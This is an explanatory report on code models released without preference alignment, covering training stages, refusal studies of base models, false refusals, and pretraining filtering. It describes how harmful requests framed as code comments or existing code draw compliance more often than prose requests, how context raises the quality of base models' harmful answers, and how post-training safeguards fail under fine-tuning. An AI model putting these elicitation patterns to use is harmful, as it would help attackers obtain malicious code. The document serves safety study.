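# Code models released without preference alignment: how they respond to harmful prompts, and what alignment changes

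## What a code model is before and after alignment

A code model is a language model trained mainly on source code so that it can complete, write, explain and repair programs. Companies and research groups publish many of these models at different stages of training for anyone to download. Some have only learned to continue code and text, while others have also learned to answer requests. Many published code models have had no alignment, which here means further training that steers a model's answers toward what people want, often a refusal when the request is harmful.

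In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, released StarChat, a chat assistant it had built from StarCoder, an open code model from the BigCode research project. Its documentation page, *Model Card for StarChat Alpha*, warns that StarChat "has not been aligned to human preferences with techniques like RLHF" and so "can produce problematic outputs (especially when prompted to do so)". RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the best-known way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. The page adds that StarChat also lacks the response filtering that OpenAI applies to ChatGPT. Such a filter is often a guard model, a separate classifier that checks prompts or answers and blocks harmful ones.

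IBM attached a shorter warning to the Granite Code base models, which it released in May 2024. In *granite-3b-code-base-2k*, the card for the smallest of them, IBM writes that the model "has not undergone any safety alignment" and may therefore produce problematic outputs. IBM has since deprecated that model and keeps it available for historical and scientific purposes, but newer code models come with similar notices. Meta released a 32-billion-parameter model for research on code in September 2025 and warns in its card, *Code World Model (CWM)*, that the model "has not been aligned on, or fully evaluated for, content risks".

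None of these cards defines "problematic". The StarChat and Granite warnings also apply to quite different models, since StarChat had been trained to hold a conversation and the Granite base model had not.

### The training stages

Training begins with pretraining. The developers split a huge collection of code and text into tokens, which are short strings such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the model to make the actual next token more probable. In symbols, training minimises the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t. During pretraining, the model learns programming languages and how to continue any text it is given.

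This objective rewards a likely continuation and has no term for whether the continuation is true, useful or safe. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's early code model Codex, says that such a model will generate code "as similar as possible to its training distribution". In *Granite Code Models*, Mishra, Stallone and colleagues (2024) report training the two smaller Granite models on 4 trillion tokens of code in 116 programming languages, then on another 500 billion tokens, a fifth of them natural language.

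Code models usually get a second exercise during pretraining, because a programmer's cursor is seldom at the end of the file. The developers cut a document at two random points into a prefix, a middle and a suffix, move the middle to the end, and mark the joins with special tokens. Predicting the rearranged text from left to right then amounts to filling a gap with both sides in view. Mishra and colleagues gave the two exercises equal weight, with a total loss of

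L = α·L_CLM + (1 − α)·L_FIM, where α = 0.5.

L_CLM is the ordinary next-token loss, and L_FIM is the fill-in-the-middle loss. In *Mellum2 Technical Report*, Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) instead varied the mixture for a recent model from JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, rearranging half of all documents in the first phase of pretraining, a tenth in the second, and half of the source-code files in the third.

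A model that has had only this training is a base model. Poolside describes its *Laguna M.1-base*, a current example with 225 billion parameters, as "a text-completion model with no instruction-following, reasoning, or tool-calling behavior". If a user types the first line of a Fibonacci function, the model writes the rest. A base model may also treat an instruction as text to continue. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, illustrates this with a small general-purpose model.

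The next stage is instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect example requests with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers, which gets it into the habit of answering. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but developers often compute the loss only on the assistant's side of the conversation, so that the model reads the request and learns to write the reply.

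Hugging Face's *Creating a Coding Assistant with StarCoder*, the 2023 post that introduced StarChat, includes a side-by-side comparison on a harmless request for a Python function that reverses a string. The base model opened with a cheerful "Sure thing!", set some of the function's attributes before defining it, discussed declaring variables in a syntax Python does not have, and never produced a working function. The instruction-tuned model wrote a function and added an example of its use. On a test set of 115 coding prompts, with OpenAI's models as judges, the tuned model outscored the base model 95.6% of the time. (The judges deserve some suspicion. On the string example GPT-4 preferred the tuned answer by 7 to 4, while ChatGPT preferred the broken one by 8 to 7.)

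A base model can act as an assistant when its prompt gives it a pattern to continue. Hugging Face got usable conversation out of untuned StarCoder by putting a long prompt before the user's question, containing a description of a helpful assistant and several sample dialogues. After instruction tuning, the user no longer has to supply the pattern.

There are still good reasons to want the untuned version, most obviously for autocomplete. Mishra and colleagues dropped the fill-in-the-middle exercise during instruction tuning (they set α to 1), and tuned code models often get worse at it. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned versions of two model families. The tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder scored 25%, 12% and 4% lower than its base version on three fill-in-the-middle measures, and 11% and 76% higher on two measures of ordinary completion.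 The tuned 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder improved slightly on one fill-in-the-middle measure but fell from 64 to 11 on another.

The last classic stage is preference alignment, which trains the model on judgements that one answer is better than another. In RLHF, people compare answers to the same prompt, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs of better and worse answers without a reward model. If the training data includes harmful requests for which the better answer is a refusal, the model can learn to refuse.

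Recent code models complicate this sequence because many of them go through extensive reinforcement learning that doesn't involve preferences. Kojic and colleagues followed instruction tuning with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, where an automatic check, such as running the program, determines whether an answer earns a reward. They list no preference stage. Meta trained CWM in a similar way and states that it had no thorough optimisation for chat "such as RLHF". A reward for correct code doesn't depend on whether the program should have been written, so knowing that a code model was trained with reinforcement learning is of little help in predicting how it will treat a harmful request.

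Some developers now publish a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, after each major stage of training. Meta did so for CWM after mid-training (an extra round of specialised pretraining), instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, according to *CWM* (2025). *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) covers a general-purpose model that went through the full sequence of pretraining, instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, and its developers also released weights from every major stage. These checkpoints let outsiders test what a single stage changed, which is hard to do by comparing models from different companies.

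### Three kinds of release that people call unaligned

People use "unaligned" for base models, models with only instruction tuning, and models whose preference training included no safety data. Safety data means training examples or preference pairs in which the good answer to a harmful request is a refusal or a safe alternative. The table lists some published code models with the training each had and what its makers disclose about safety data.

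| Maker | Model | Training after pretraining | Safety data in that training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite-3B-Code-Base | none | none |
| Hugging Face | StarChat-β | instruction tuning | filtered out |
| JetBrains | Mellum2 Instruct SFT | instruction tuning | included |
| Hugging Face | StarChat2 | instruction tuning, then DPO | not stated |
| Meta | CWM | instruction tuning, then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | not aligned on content risks |

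A base model has not gone through a training stage that teaches it to answer requests or decline them. Its pretraining data may still include many requests and answers. Mishra and colleagues put instruction datasets into the second phase of Granite's pretraining, and Kojic and colleagues did the same from the second phase of Mellum2's. The models learned to predict these examples as text, so they are still base models, but "base" no longer implies that a model has never been trained on examples of an assistant's answers. On the card *Mellum2 12B A2.5B Base*, JetBrains offers its base model as a starting point for users' "own fine-tuning, alignment, or domain adaptation". Poolside has not made the base version of one of its newer models public, so the card *Laguna S 2.1-base* directs researchers to ask for access.

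Code models with instruction tuning but no preference training differ in how much safety training they received. Hugging Face tuned StarChat-β, the second model in the series, on an "uncensored" set of dialogues, and reports on the model card that removing the dataset's built-in alignment made the model more helpful at coding. JetBrains tuned the Mellum2 checkpoint in the table on a mix that includes safety data alongside coding, tool use and general chat. The label "no RLHF" fits both models, but it comes close to meaning "no safety training" only for StarChat-β.

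Preference training without safety data is the easiest case to misread, because the model has had some alignment. StarChat2 may be an example. Hugging Face trained it with DPO on two public sets of preference pairs, yet its model card repeats the statement from earlier cards that the model has not been aligned to human preferences. The company may have copied the statement without updating it, or it may have meant "human preferences" literally, since it describes the training data as synthetic. Its announcement of the model supports a third reading, that the alignment was aimed at chat rather than safety. In it, Hugging Face asked whether it could "align code generation models to be good at chat" without losing their other abilities. Preference pairs chosen for that purpose teach a model which of two replies is more helpful. The company does not report whether these pairs also contain refusals,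 so it is unclear whether StarChat2 belongs in this category.

### What counts as a problematic output

The warnings cover at least four different things, and the training stages bear on them differently.

- Malicious code is software whose purpose is harm, such as ransomware or a keylogger. Example: a program that records everything typed on a laptop and hides from the laptop's owner.
- Harmful advice in prose is the same kind of help without the program. Example: an explanation of how to talk a help desk into resetting a stranger's password.
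- Toxic or biased text can turn up in a chat reply, a code comment or the logic of a function. Example: a comment that calls the previous programmer an idiot.
- Insecure code has an honest purpose and a flaw that an attacker could use. Example: `query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"`, which lets a visitor type database commands into the name box.

(Hugging Face also warns of invented web addresses and of code that does not compile. Those are plain errors, and they matter much less here.)

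Models usually produce malicious code, harmful advice and toxic text in response to a request, as the phrase "especially when prompted to do so" indicates. A harmful prompt is a request, or the opening of a text, whose natural answer would help cause harm or would itself be abusive. A model complies if it gives the harmful content and refuses if it declines to. An incoherent answer is neither and should be counted separately because, as the string-reversal example shows, a base model can fail to help an attacker for the same reason it fails to help anyone else. Bias can also appear without being requested. Hugging Face expects its models to reflect the skewed demographics of GitHub's users, and such a skew can show in an answer to a neutral question.

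Some requests are hard to classify as harmful or harmless. A request for a port scanner, a tool that lists the open ports on a network, is dual-use because the answer is equally useful to the network's administrator and an intruder. A model can also err in the other direction with a false refusal, declining a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, it might refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a child process, which only means stopping a running program.

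Code models can produce insecure code in response to ordinary requests, such as a request for a login page. In *Mellum 4b base gguf*, Pavlichenko, Nazarov and colleagues tell users not to assume that suggestions from JetBrains' first Mellum, a base model for code completion, are secure. They do not limit this warning to particular prompts. The Codex researchers described a related failure in 2021. If a user's code contains subtle mistakes, a model that imitates its training data may continue with code that looks good but is wrong, even though it is capable of better. They classed this as misalignment rather than incompetence, which would mean that the model could not write the correct version. They also expected the problem to persist, and perhaps get worse, as models grew.

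Teaching a model to refuse does not help the person with the login page, who made a reasonable request and needs a correct answer.

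## How a base model continues a harmful prompt

A base model treats the prompt as the start of a document and continues it. Whether the output helps an attacker depends on how training documents with similar openings continued.

### The prompt as the opening of a document

Let x be the prompt and y a continuation made of the tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₙ. The probability that the model writes y is a product of next-token probabilities:

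p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each factor in this product is the probability of a token given the text before it, the same quantity that pretraining adjusted. The prompt takes the place of the earlier part of a training document, and no factor represents a user or a request.

The product is exact but hard to reason with, since a long answer has hundreds of factors. It helps to write the same probability as a sum over the kinds of document, d, that the prompt might open:

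p(y | x) = Σ p(d | x) · p(y | x, d), summed over all d

Here p(d | x) is the probability that a document starting with x is of kind d, and p(y | x, d) is the probability that a document of that kind continues with y. The formula describes how a good predictor of mixed text should behave. The model doesn't keep a list of document kinds or carry out this sum, but the formula makes some otherwise odd results easy to understand.

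Suppose the prompt describes a program that secretly copies someone's saved passwords. The prompt could be the start of a repository file, a forum thread or a dialogue with an AI assistant. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Kind of document | Chance that it complies | Probability with the plain prompt | Probability with a chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository file | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
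| Forum thread | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Assistant dialogue | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

With the plain prompt, the chance of compliance is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.69, or 69%. A chat template is fixed text that labels the request as the user's turn and opens the assistant's turn. It makes an assistant dialogue much more likely, and compliance falls to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.38, or 38%. The model itself is the same in both cases, and so is the "chance that it complies" column. Only the guess about the document has moved. (The other 31% and 62% are not all refusals. A forum thread can also turn into an argument about password managers.)

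The model's implicit guess about what kind of document it is continuing changes as it writes, because each new token joins the context for the next one. Suppose "I'm sorry" opens the continuation in 0.1% of the repository files, 2% of the forum threads and 40% of the assistant dialogues. If the model produces those words after the plain prompt, the probability of an assistant dialogue rises from 10% to 86%, and the rest of the text will probably read like an assistant's refusal. An opening line of working code lowers that probability instead.

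### What comes out in practice

Imagine typing "How do I read my flatmate's messages without her noticing?" into a base model, with no template around it. The continuation could take any of these forms:

- The model continues with harmful content: "Wait until she leaves her phone unlocked, then…"
- It repeats the question, or adds another like it: "How do I read my flatmate's emails without her noticing?"
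- It drifts off: "Posted in Household, 14 replies. Also, has anyone else had trouble with the new router?"
- It produces a claim of ignorance: "I don't know how to do that."
- It produces a real refusal: "I won't help with that. Her messages are private."

The first is compliance, and the second and third are neither compliance nor refusal. However, an automatic scorer can easily count the claim of ignorance as a refusal.

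Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe most of these failures in *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning*. They write that base models repeat questions, invent extra ones, add unrequested background, or answer "I don't know". They also gave five general-purpose base models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, 240 harmful questions on subjects including malware and fraud, adding only a pair of labels to mark the query and the answer. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5 on several qualities. The models' average scores ranged from 3.05 to 3.93 for relevance, defined as how well the response obeyed the malicious instruction. Averages ranged from 1.38 to 2.21 for depth and from 1.52 to 2.18 for technical detail.

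The typical response was therefore on topic but thin. This offers only limited reassurance, because Wang and colleagues also found that suitable context can make base models' harmful answers much more useful.

### A code comment and a chat question

The same harmful purpose can reach a code model in two quite different forms. One is a comment above an empty function:

```python
# Record every key pressed and upload the log each hour
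def record_keys():
```

The other is a question: "Can you write me a program that records every key pressed and uploads the log each hour?"

In a source file, a comment like the first one nearly always describes the function beneath it, and its writer had already decided to write that function. Programmers who object to keyloggers don't write a comment introducing one and then state their objection in the function body. So the model gives almost all of the probability to "repository file", and the likely continuation is code. (The code may still be broken, or the body may be only a note to finish it later.) If the editor also gives the model the code below the cursor, as in the fill-in-the-middle exercise, a later line that calls `record_keys()` makes an actual function body even more likely.

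The question has a less obvious place in a collection of source code. It could come from an issue thread, a tutorial or a list of frequently asked questions, and what follows it varies widely across those documents. BigCode's *StarCoderBase* is a base model trained on GitHub code in more than 80 programming languages. According to its model card, a plain command to write a square-root function doesn't work well. A "Tech Assistant" prompt helps, much like the long prompt that Hugging Face put in front of StarCoder. In the sum above, such a prompt raises the probability of an assistant dialogue, and it presumably also brings in whatever the model has learned about how assistants react to harmful requests.

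Some evidence suggests that the form of a request for malicious code matters, though it doesn't come from base models. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of prompt sets for malicious code, includes results from RMCBench, a 2024 set of 473 prompts. The 11 models tested, including ChatGPT-4, refused 40.36% of the requests that described the program in words and 11.52% of those that started from existing code. The continuation account would lead one to expect a gap in this direction. But the two groups of prompts may differ in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to form alone.

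Researchers can measure how often a base model produces harmful text without using the chat format. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), researchers rewrote existing harmful requests as text openings for a model to complete. A general-purpose base model with 1.7 billion parameters and ordinary pretraining produced harmful completions 44% of the time. A second base model, whose pretraining text the researchers had made safer, did so 11% of the time, so one model's rate does not represent base models in general.

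There is much less evidence for code models. There seem to be no published tests from 2025 or 2026 that give harmful prompts to an untuned code model and count how often it complies, refuses or produces nonsense. The keylogger comparison above is therefore a prediction based on how these models learn. It would be easy to test, because many base code models are free for anyone to download.

### How often base models refuse

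In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) state that "base models do not refuse harmful requests". They explain that a base model only predicts the next token, so it is likely to follow a question with another question. This was a common view at the time. They offered it as background to a study of chat models and gave no count of base models' answers.

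A few months later, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) measured how often base models refuse harmful requests in *Base LLMs refuse too*. The paper corrected the earlier work, with which it shares an author, Neel Nanda. They gave 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set, to three general-purpose base models and a chat version of each. The base models were Qwen 1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Gemma 2 with 9 billion and LLaMA 1 with 7 billion. On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests.

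A program counted an answer as a refusal if it started with a common refusal phrase such as "I cannot", "As an AI" or "I'm sorry", and the researchers also looked through the answers by hand as a sanity check. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, so each prompt gave one fixed answer. The 48% is therefore the share of prompts that the model refused, not the chance that it would refuse a given prompt if its answers were sampled.

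The base models refused 48% of harmful requests but only 3% of harmless ones. If they had been producing refusal phrases at random, or whenever they saw a chat format, the two rates would have been similar. Something about the harmful requests made refusal a more likely continuation, partly because pretraining text can contain refusals.

Many of the refusals from Qwen and Gemma looked like those of a chat model. LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, unlike the long moral explanations from its chat version. Often the speaker in the LLaMA text said it didn't understand the request or couldn't carry it out, which Kissane and colleagues call an "incompetent refusal". The model was weak in other ways too, and sometimes just repeated the instruction.

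All these results came from prompts in a chat format. Qwen's base model worked with the official chat template, but Gemma's mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense until the researchers altered the template slightly, for example by changing the label for the reply from "model" to "assistant". They removed an introductory description of a helpful and polite assistant from LLaMA's prompt because they didn't want the base model to pick up too much from its context. They caution against reading much into the exact rates, since small edits to a prompt can change a base model's output significantly.

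A later check in the discussion under the post tested for the effect in Pythia, a 12-billion-parameter base model. Pythia's training data is public, which answered the worry that the other models might not be pure base models. With plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests and often produced nonsense. With the description of a helpful assistant in front, it refused 100%, though many of the refusals were incompetent. Another commenter suggested that a base model would probably predict a "henchman" to be much less scrupulous than an "assistant", which fits the sum over documents well.

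The template also explains much of the disagreement between the two papers. To examine base models' internal activity, Arditi and colleagues put nothing before the instruction and only a line break after it. A base model may well continue a bare question like that with more questions. Kissane and colleagues supplied an assistant's turn for the model to fill, and the model refused about half the time. The general claim that base models do not refuse is wrong, but it may still fairly describe a base model without a template.

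Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a newer general-purpose model, Llama 3.1 8B, in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They sampled 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts and again put "User" and "Assistant" labels around them. The base model refused 21% of the harmful prompts and 1% of the harmless ones. A version with instruction tuning alone refused 99% of the harmful prompts, and Meta's fully trained chat version refused 98%. The basic finding held up, since the base model refused selectively and far less often than the tuned versions. Its refusal rate on harmful prompts was less than half the earlier average, a bigger gap than chance would explain with 100 prompts. But the harmful prompts, the model and the list of phrases had all changed, so the gap doesn't show that newer base models refuse less.

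### Inability that looks like refusal

Phrase matching can count a harmful answer as a refusal or a harmless one as compliance. Arditi and colleagues give examples of both from chat models whose refusals they had disabled. One answer began by declining to write a break-in script but then outlined how to break in, so it counted as a refusal. Another answered a request for a bomb tutorial with a harmless recipe based on baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt, roughly the ingredients of a bath bomb. It contained no refusal phrase, so it counted as compliance. To catch such cases, the researchers added a second score from a guard model, which judged whether each answer was harmful.

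For base models, the bigger problem is that an inability to answer can look like a refusal. Du and colleagues included "I don't" in their list of refusal phrases, so an answer that starts "I don't know" counts toward the refusal rate. The distinction matters for safety because a model that lacks the knowledge may gain it from further training or a better prompt, and a larger model in the same family may already have it.

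*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused all 500 harmful prompts it was given in Hausa, a West African language. The paper calls this its base model, but "base" only means that the model had not yet been tuned on Hausa safety data. It was a chat model that had already been instruction-tuned. The result is therefore not evidence about pretrained-only models, though it does show clearly how a refusal rate can mislead.

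Google's Gemini judged each answer safe or unsafe, and every safe answer counted as a refusal. Gemini also rated 96.2% of the answers as low in quality. When given a prompt about how to steal candles from a particular shop, the model described the shop in garbled Hausa. This counted as a refusal because it was harmless, although the model hadn't declined the request. The model also did badly on harmless prompts. For example, when asked about a word for a Hausa dish, it answered in Chinese. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that its apparent safety came largely from its weak Hausa.

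They then tuned the model on examples of good answers, first on 3,000 that people had corrected and then on those plus 7,000 raw machine translations. They applied DPO to each tuned version. In the table, helpfulness and quality run from 0 to 1, with half credit for middling answers.

| Version | "Refusals" of harmful prompts | False refusals | Helpfulness on harmless prompts | Quality of answers to harmful prompts |
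|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Hausa tuning | 100% | 9.6% | 0.256 | 0.021 |
| Instruction tuning, corrected data | 100% | 40.5% | 0.180 | 0.238 |
| The same, then DPO | 100% | 11.0% | 0.255 | 0.023 |
| Instruction tuning, all data | 100% | 24.5% | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| The same, then DPO | 100% | 11.0% | 0.235 | 0.036 |

The refusal rate is the same in every row, so it can't be used to judge the effect of training. The other columns show that instruction tuning taught the model to write refusals in readable Hausa but also led to many more false refusals. Both figures were better with the larger, rougher data set than with the corrected data alone. After DPO, false refusals fell to 11%, but the quality of the answers dropped sharply.

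Lemofouet and colleagues interpret this as instruction tuning teaching the model how to refuse fluently and DPO teaching it when to refuse. They attribute the loss of fluency to DPO's objective, which rewards a preference for one answer over another and doesn't directly reward good Hausa. The claim that DPO teaches the model when to refuse is doubtful. On every measure in the table, both DPO versions land within about 0.02 (or two percentage points) of the model before any Hausa tuning. Their sample answers to harmful prompts are also repetitive, incoherent and without a refusal, much like that model's. DPO seems more likely to have undone most of what instruction tuning had taught, removing the false refusals along with the real ones.

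## How pretraining data affects harmful continuations and refusals

Developers can change which documents a base model learns to continue and what continuations it learns. They have scanned their data for malware and filtered or rewritten harmful text. They have also added examples of assistants answering requests, often for reasons other than safety.

### What goes into a code model

StarCoderBase is a well-documented example because BigCode published its training data. Stanford CRFM's *BigCode/HuggingFace/ServiceNow* (2024), a transparency report on the model, lists 783 GB of code, 54 GB of issue threads (where users report and argue about bugs), 32 GB of commits (saved changes, each with a short message) and 13 GB of notebooks. *StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023) puts natural language at roughly a fifth of the training tokens.

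BigCode's next generation of models also trained on code reviews, documentation, programming books and about 11 million Stack Overflow questions with their answers, plus Wikipedia for the larger models (*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, 2024). BigCode replaced people's names in these discussions with labels such as "username_1", so the threads look much like chat transcripts. A base code model has therefore trained on many exchanges in which one person asks for help and another gives it or declines.

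Some code models have broader training data. Meta built Code Llama on Llama 2, a general-purpose model already trained on a large amount of web text. That text provides many more possible continuations for a harmful request written in prose, including crime fiction and impatient replies from forum moderators.

Public repositories also contain malware. A keylogger's source code might come from a student's coursework, a security firm's training material or a criminal's toolkit, and pretraining applies the same next-token loss in each case.

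### Scanning for malware

Hugging Face hosts The Stack, BigCode's collection of openly licensed code. Li and colleagues report that Hugging Face's malware scanner flagged 654 files in the collection, and that BigCode removed them before releasing the version used for StarCoder. Stanford CRFM identifies the scanner as ClamAV, a free antivirus program. BigCode also decided against publishing the flagged files as a separate dataset, although security researchers might have found it useful.

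For StarCoder2, BigCode scanned for malware using ClamAV and another supplier's detection rules, except those most prone to false alarms. According to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, this removed 59,442 of 654 million files, or 0.009%. Both the collection and the rules had changed, so the higher count doesn't show that malware had become more common.

ClamAV looks for signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware. *Automatically Mining Program Build Information via Signature Matching* (2013) describes several types. The simplest is a fingerprint of a whole file, which stops matching if a single character changes. Others are strings of bytes, either fixed or with gaps, and the most elaborate are small programs that can search for any pattern their writer can specify. *Google Android* (2009), a review of phone security, notes that signature scanners raise few false alarms but detect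 only known malware and need constant updates.

Malware signatures may miss a newly written keylogger with tidy comments, or a harmless-looking script that becomes harmful when someone uses it on another person's computer. BigCode also didn't scan the documentation, Stack Overflow answers, Wikipedia articles or scientific papers in StarCoder2's data, so a prose explanation of how ransomware works would have stayed in.

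Plain text, HTML, JavaScript and VBScript accounted for the most detections in the scan, while Python, C and Java were not among the top ten languages. Two of the ten most common signatures were for spam. The detected files therefore look more like infected web pages and junk mail than the source code of malware projects.

Scanning the dataset for malicious code is still a reasonable way to protect people who download it, but a very weak way to change the model's behaviour. Removing one file in 11,000 can hardly affect how likely the model is to write a keylogger after a comment announcing one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that undetected malicious code may remain and that StarCoder might be able to generate malware, which its licence forbids.

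### Does training on code make a model less toxic?

Li and colleagues also tested StarCoderBase for bias and toxicity, alongside another code model and the general-purpose LLaMA. All three were base models.

The bias test, StereoSet, gives a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped word to fill the same gap in a sentence. A model's stereotype score is the percentage of sentences for which it prefers the stereotyped word, so 50 is ideal. To test toxicity, the researchers used 10,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection that often leads language models to produce abusive text. They counted the continuations that a classifier flagged as toxic and those that contained a word from a list of offensive terms.

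| Model | Stereotype score | Flagged by the classifier | Contained a listed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 63.40 | 0.74% | 1.43% |
| CodeGen-Multi-16B | 61.29 | 0.21% | 0.82% |
| StarCoderBase | 55.53 | 0.42% | 1.12% |

StarCoderBase did better than LLaMA on every measure. Its lower stereotype score doesn't seem to come from poor English, since it preferred a meaningful word to an unrelated one 86% of the time, close to LLaMA's 88%.

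*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* cites this work for the general claim that models trained mainly on code produce less harmful content than models trained on general web text. Two code models and one general model are weak evidence for such a broad claim, especially since they differ in much besides their share of code. The absolute difference is also small, at about 42 flagged continuations in 10,000 against 74. A code model can also score well without being any more polite, because if it follows half a sentence of prose with a line of HTML, there is no abuse for the classifier to flag.

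BigCode's later tests provide a partial check because they included Code Llama. On a toxicity score that averages the classifier's probabilities, both sizes of Code Llama scored 0.04, as did all three sizes of StarCoderBase. The three StarCoder2 models scored between 0.05 and 0.08. By this measure, Code Llama, which was first trained on general web text, was no more toxic than StarCoderBase, which was trained almost entirely on GitHub. Code Llama's later training on code may have erased an earlier difference, but the tests included no general-purpose model to check this against.

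Two code models wrote less abusive prose than LLaMA-13B when continuing ordinary sentences. The prompts didn't request anything harmful or involve writing programs, so the results are weak evidence of how these models would respond to a request for malicious code.

### Why recent base models sometimes refuse

Kissane and colleagues found that base models refused about half of harmful requests in a chat format, which started an argument about where the refusals came from.

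One possible reason models refuse without any safety training is that their pretraining data contains enough ChatGPT transcripts for them to predict a refusal. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people posted huge numbers of its answers online, including its refusals. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came later, and many of their refusals sounded like a chatbot's.

Developers may also have added assistant-style text deliberately. Qwen's developers say they used Qwen models to write some of Qwen2's pretraining data, and that they mixed in instruction data, as they had for earlier Qwen models. The instruction data would help explain why the Qwen 1.5 base model worked so well with the official chat template.

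Filtering pretraining data may also make refusals a larger share of the replies to harmful questions, even though it adds no new refusals. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce unsafe text. If 100 forum threads begin with a harmful question, and people help in 80 of them and decline in 20, deleting 60 of the helpful threads raises the share of refusals from 20% to 50%.

The least exotic explanation is that people refuse things online all the time. They also say "sorry, I don't know how to do that".

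Pretraining on chatbot transcripts isn't necessary for a base model to refuse harmful requests, and there is no sign that synthetic data or safety filtering is either. Meta trained LLaMA 1 on data from before ChatGPT, and Kissane and colleagues considered it a pure base model, but it still refused about half of the harmful requests. In another group's tests, Llama 2's base model, whose pretraining data ended in September 2022, also refused, as did Pythia, though at a much lower rate.

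Filtering and chatbot text in pretraining data could still affect how often a model refuses and how it words the refusal. LLaMA 1's blunt, often incompetent refusals are roughly what one would expect from a model trained on ordinary people's posts, though its general weakness may also have played a part. One commenter who had blamed filtering withdrew the argument after thinking about LLaMA 1, but still suspected that filtering and chatbot text explained the more eloquent refusals of newer models. The best reading of the evidence so far seems to be that a model can learn from human writing alone that people sometimes refuse, and probably learns to refuse like an assistant from newer data.

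StarCoderBase would be a good test of where refusals come from. Stanford CRFM records no synthetic data in the model's training set and no filter for harmful content apart from a virus scan. It dates the repositories to between January 2015 and March 2022, before ChatGPT's release, though these dates may not cover the issue threads. If StarCoderBase refused harmful requests but not harmless ones when given "User" and "Assistant" labels, the refusals would probably come from discussions between programmers. StarCoder2 would be a weaker test because its Stack Overflow data runs to September 2023, after ChatGPT's release.

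### What "base" means now

Base models built for research on pretraining can also have instruction data in their pretraining, as Granite and Mellum2 do. The models in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) had no separate instruction-tuning stage, but their last phase of pretraining included Flan, a collection of instruction examples with 8.43 billion tokens.

Among current releases, Poolside's Laguna M.1-base comes closest to being presented as a base model trained without instruction data. Poolside states that it has no instruction-following behaviour, but a model can train on some instruction data without becoming good at following instructions. An older model with public training data, such as Pythia or StarCoderBase, is a safer choice for a study that needs a base model without such data.

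### Removing dangerous knowledge

If pretraining data can accidentally teach a model to refuse, developers might also be able to choose data that makes a model safer. The simplest method is to leave out dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tried this with biological information that could help someone make a weapon.

The researchers started with a list of suspicious terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 biology papers. A small classifier then checked every training document containing at least two of these terms for concerning content. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed all documents with at least two of the terms, about 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The researchers then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data.

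On multiple-choice questions about the risky topics, where guessing would score 25%, the unfiltered model scored 43.6% and a filtered model scored 33.9%. The classifier helped filter the data for the filtered model's last training phase, so less data was removed. The filtered model scored 44.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 45.7% for the unfiltered model. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

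The filtered models also resisted further training on harmful material for much longer than safeguards added after pretraining, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. They were still resistant after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of the relevant biology. This matters for open models, which anyone can download and modify. An attacker has to teach a filtered model the harmful facts from scratch, whereas a model that only refuses to share them still contains them.

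However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and it did well when given a passage that contained the answer. Circuit breaking, a later stage of training that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful topics, could block this. No combination of defences withstood both retraining and a passage with the answer. The tests covered only multiple-choice questions in one field, and the models were well behind the best of their size.

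### Rewriting and tagging harmful text

*Safety Pretraining* takes nearly the opposite approach, keeping harmful subjects in the data but changing how they are presented. The researchers scored web text for harm from 0 to 5. They had a language model rewrite moderately harmful passages with context and warnings, and turn the most harmful ones into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why. Malware and hacking were among the subjects. They also had these dialogues rewritten as educational articles about ethics.

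The researchers also inserted a special warning token at random points in harmful text. When the trained model generates text, a modified search procedure checks how likely the model is to produce that token after each candidate continuation. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest probability and chooses from the rest.

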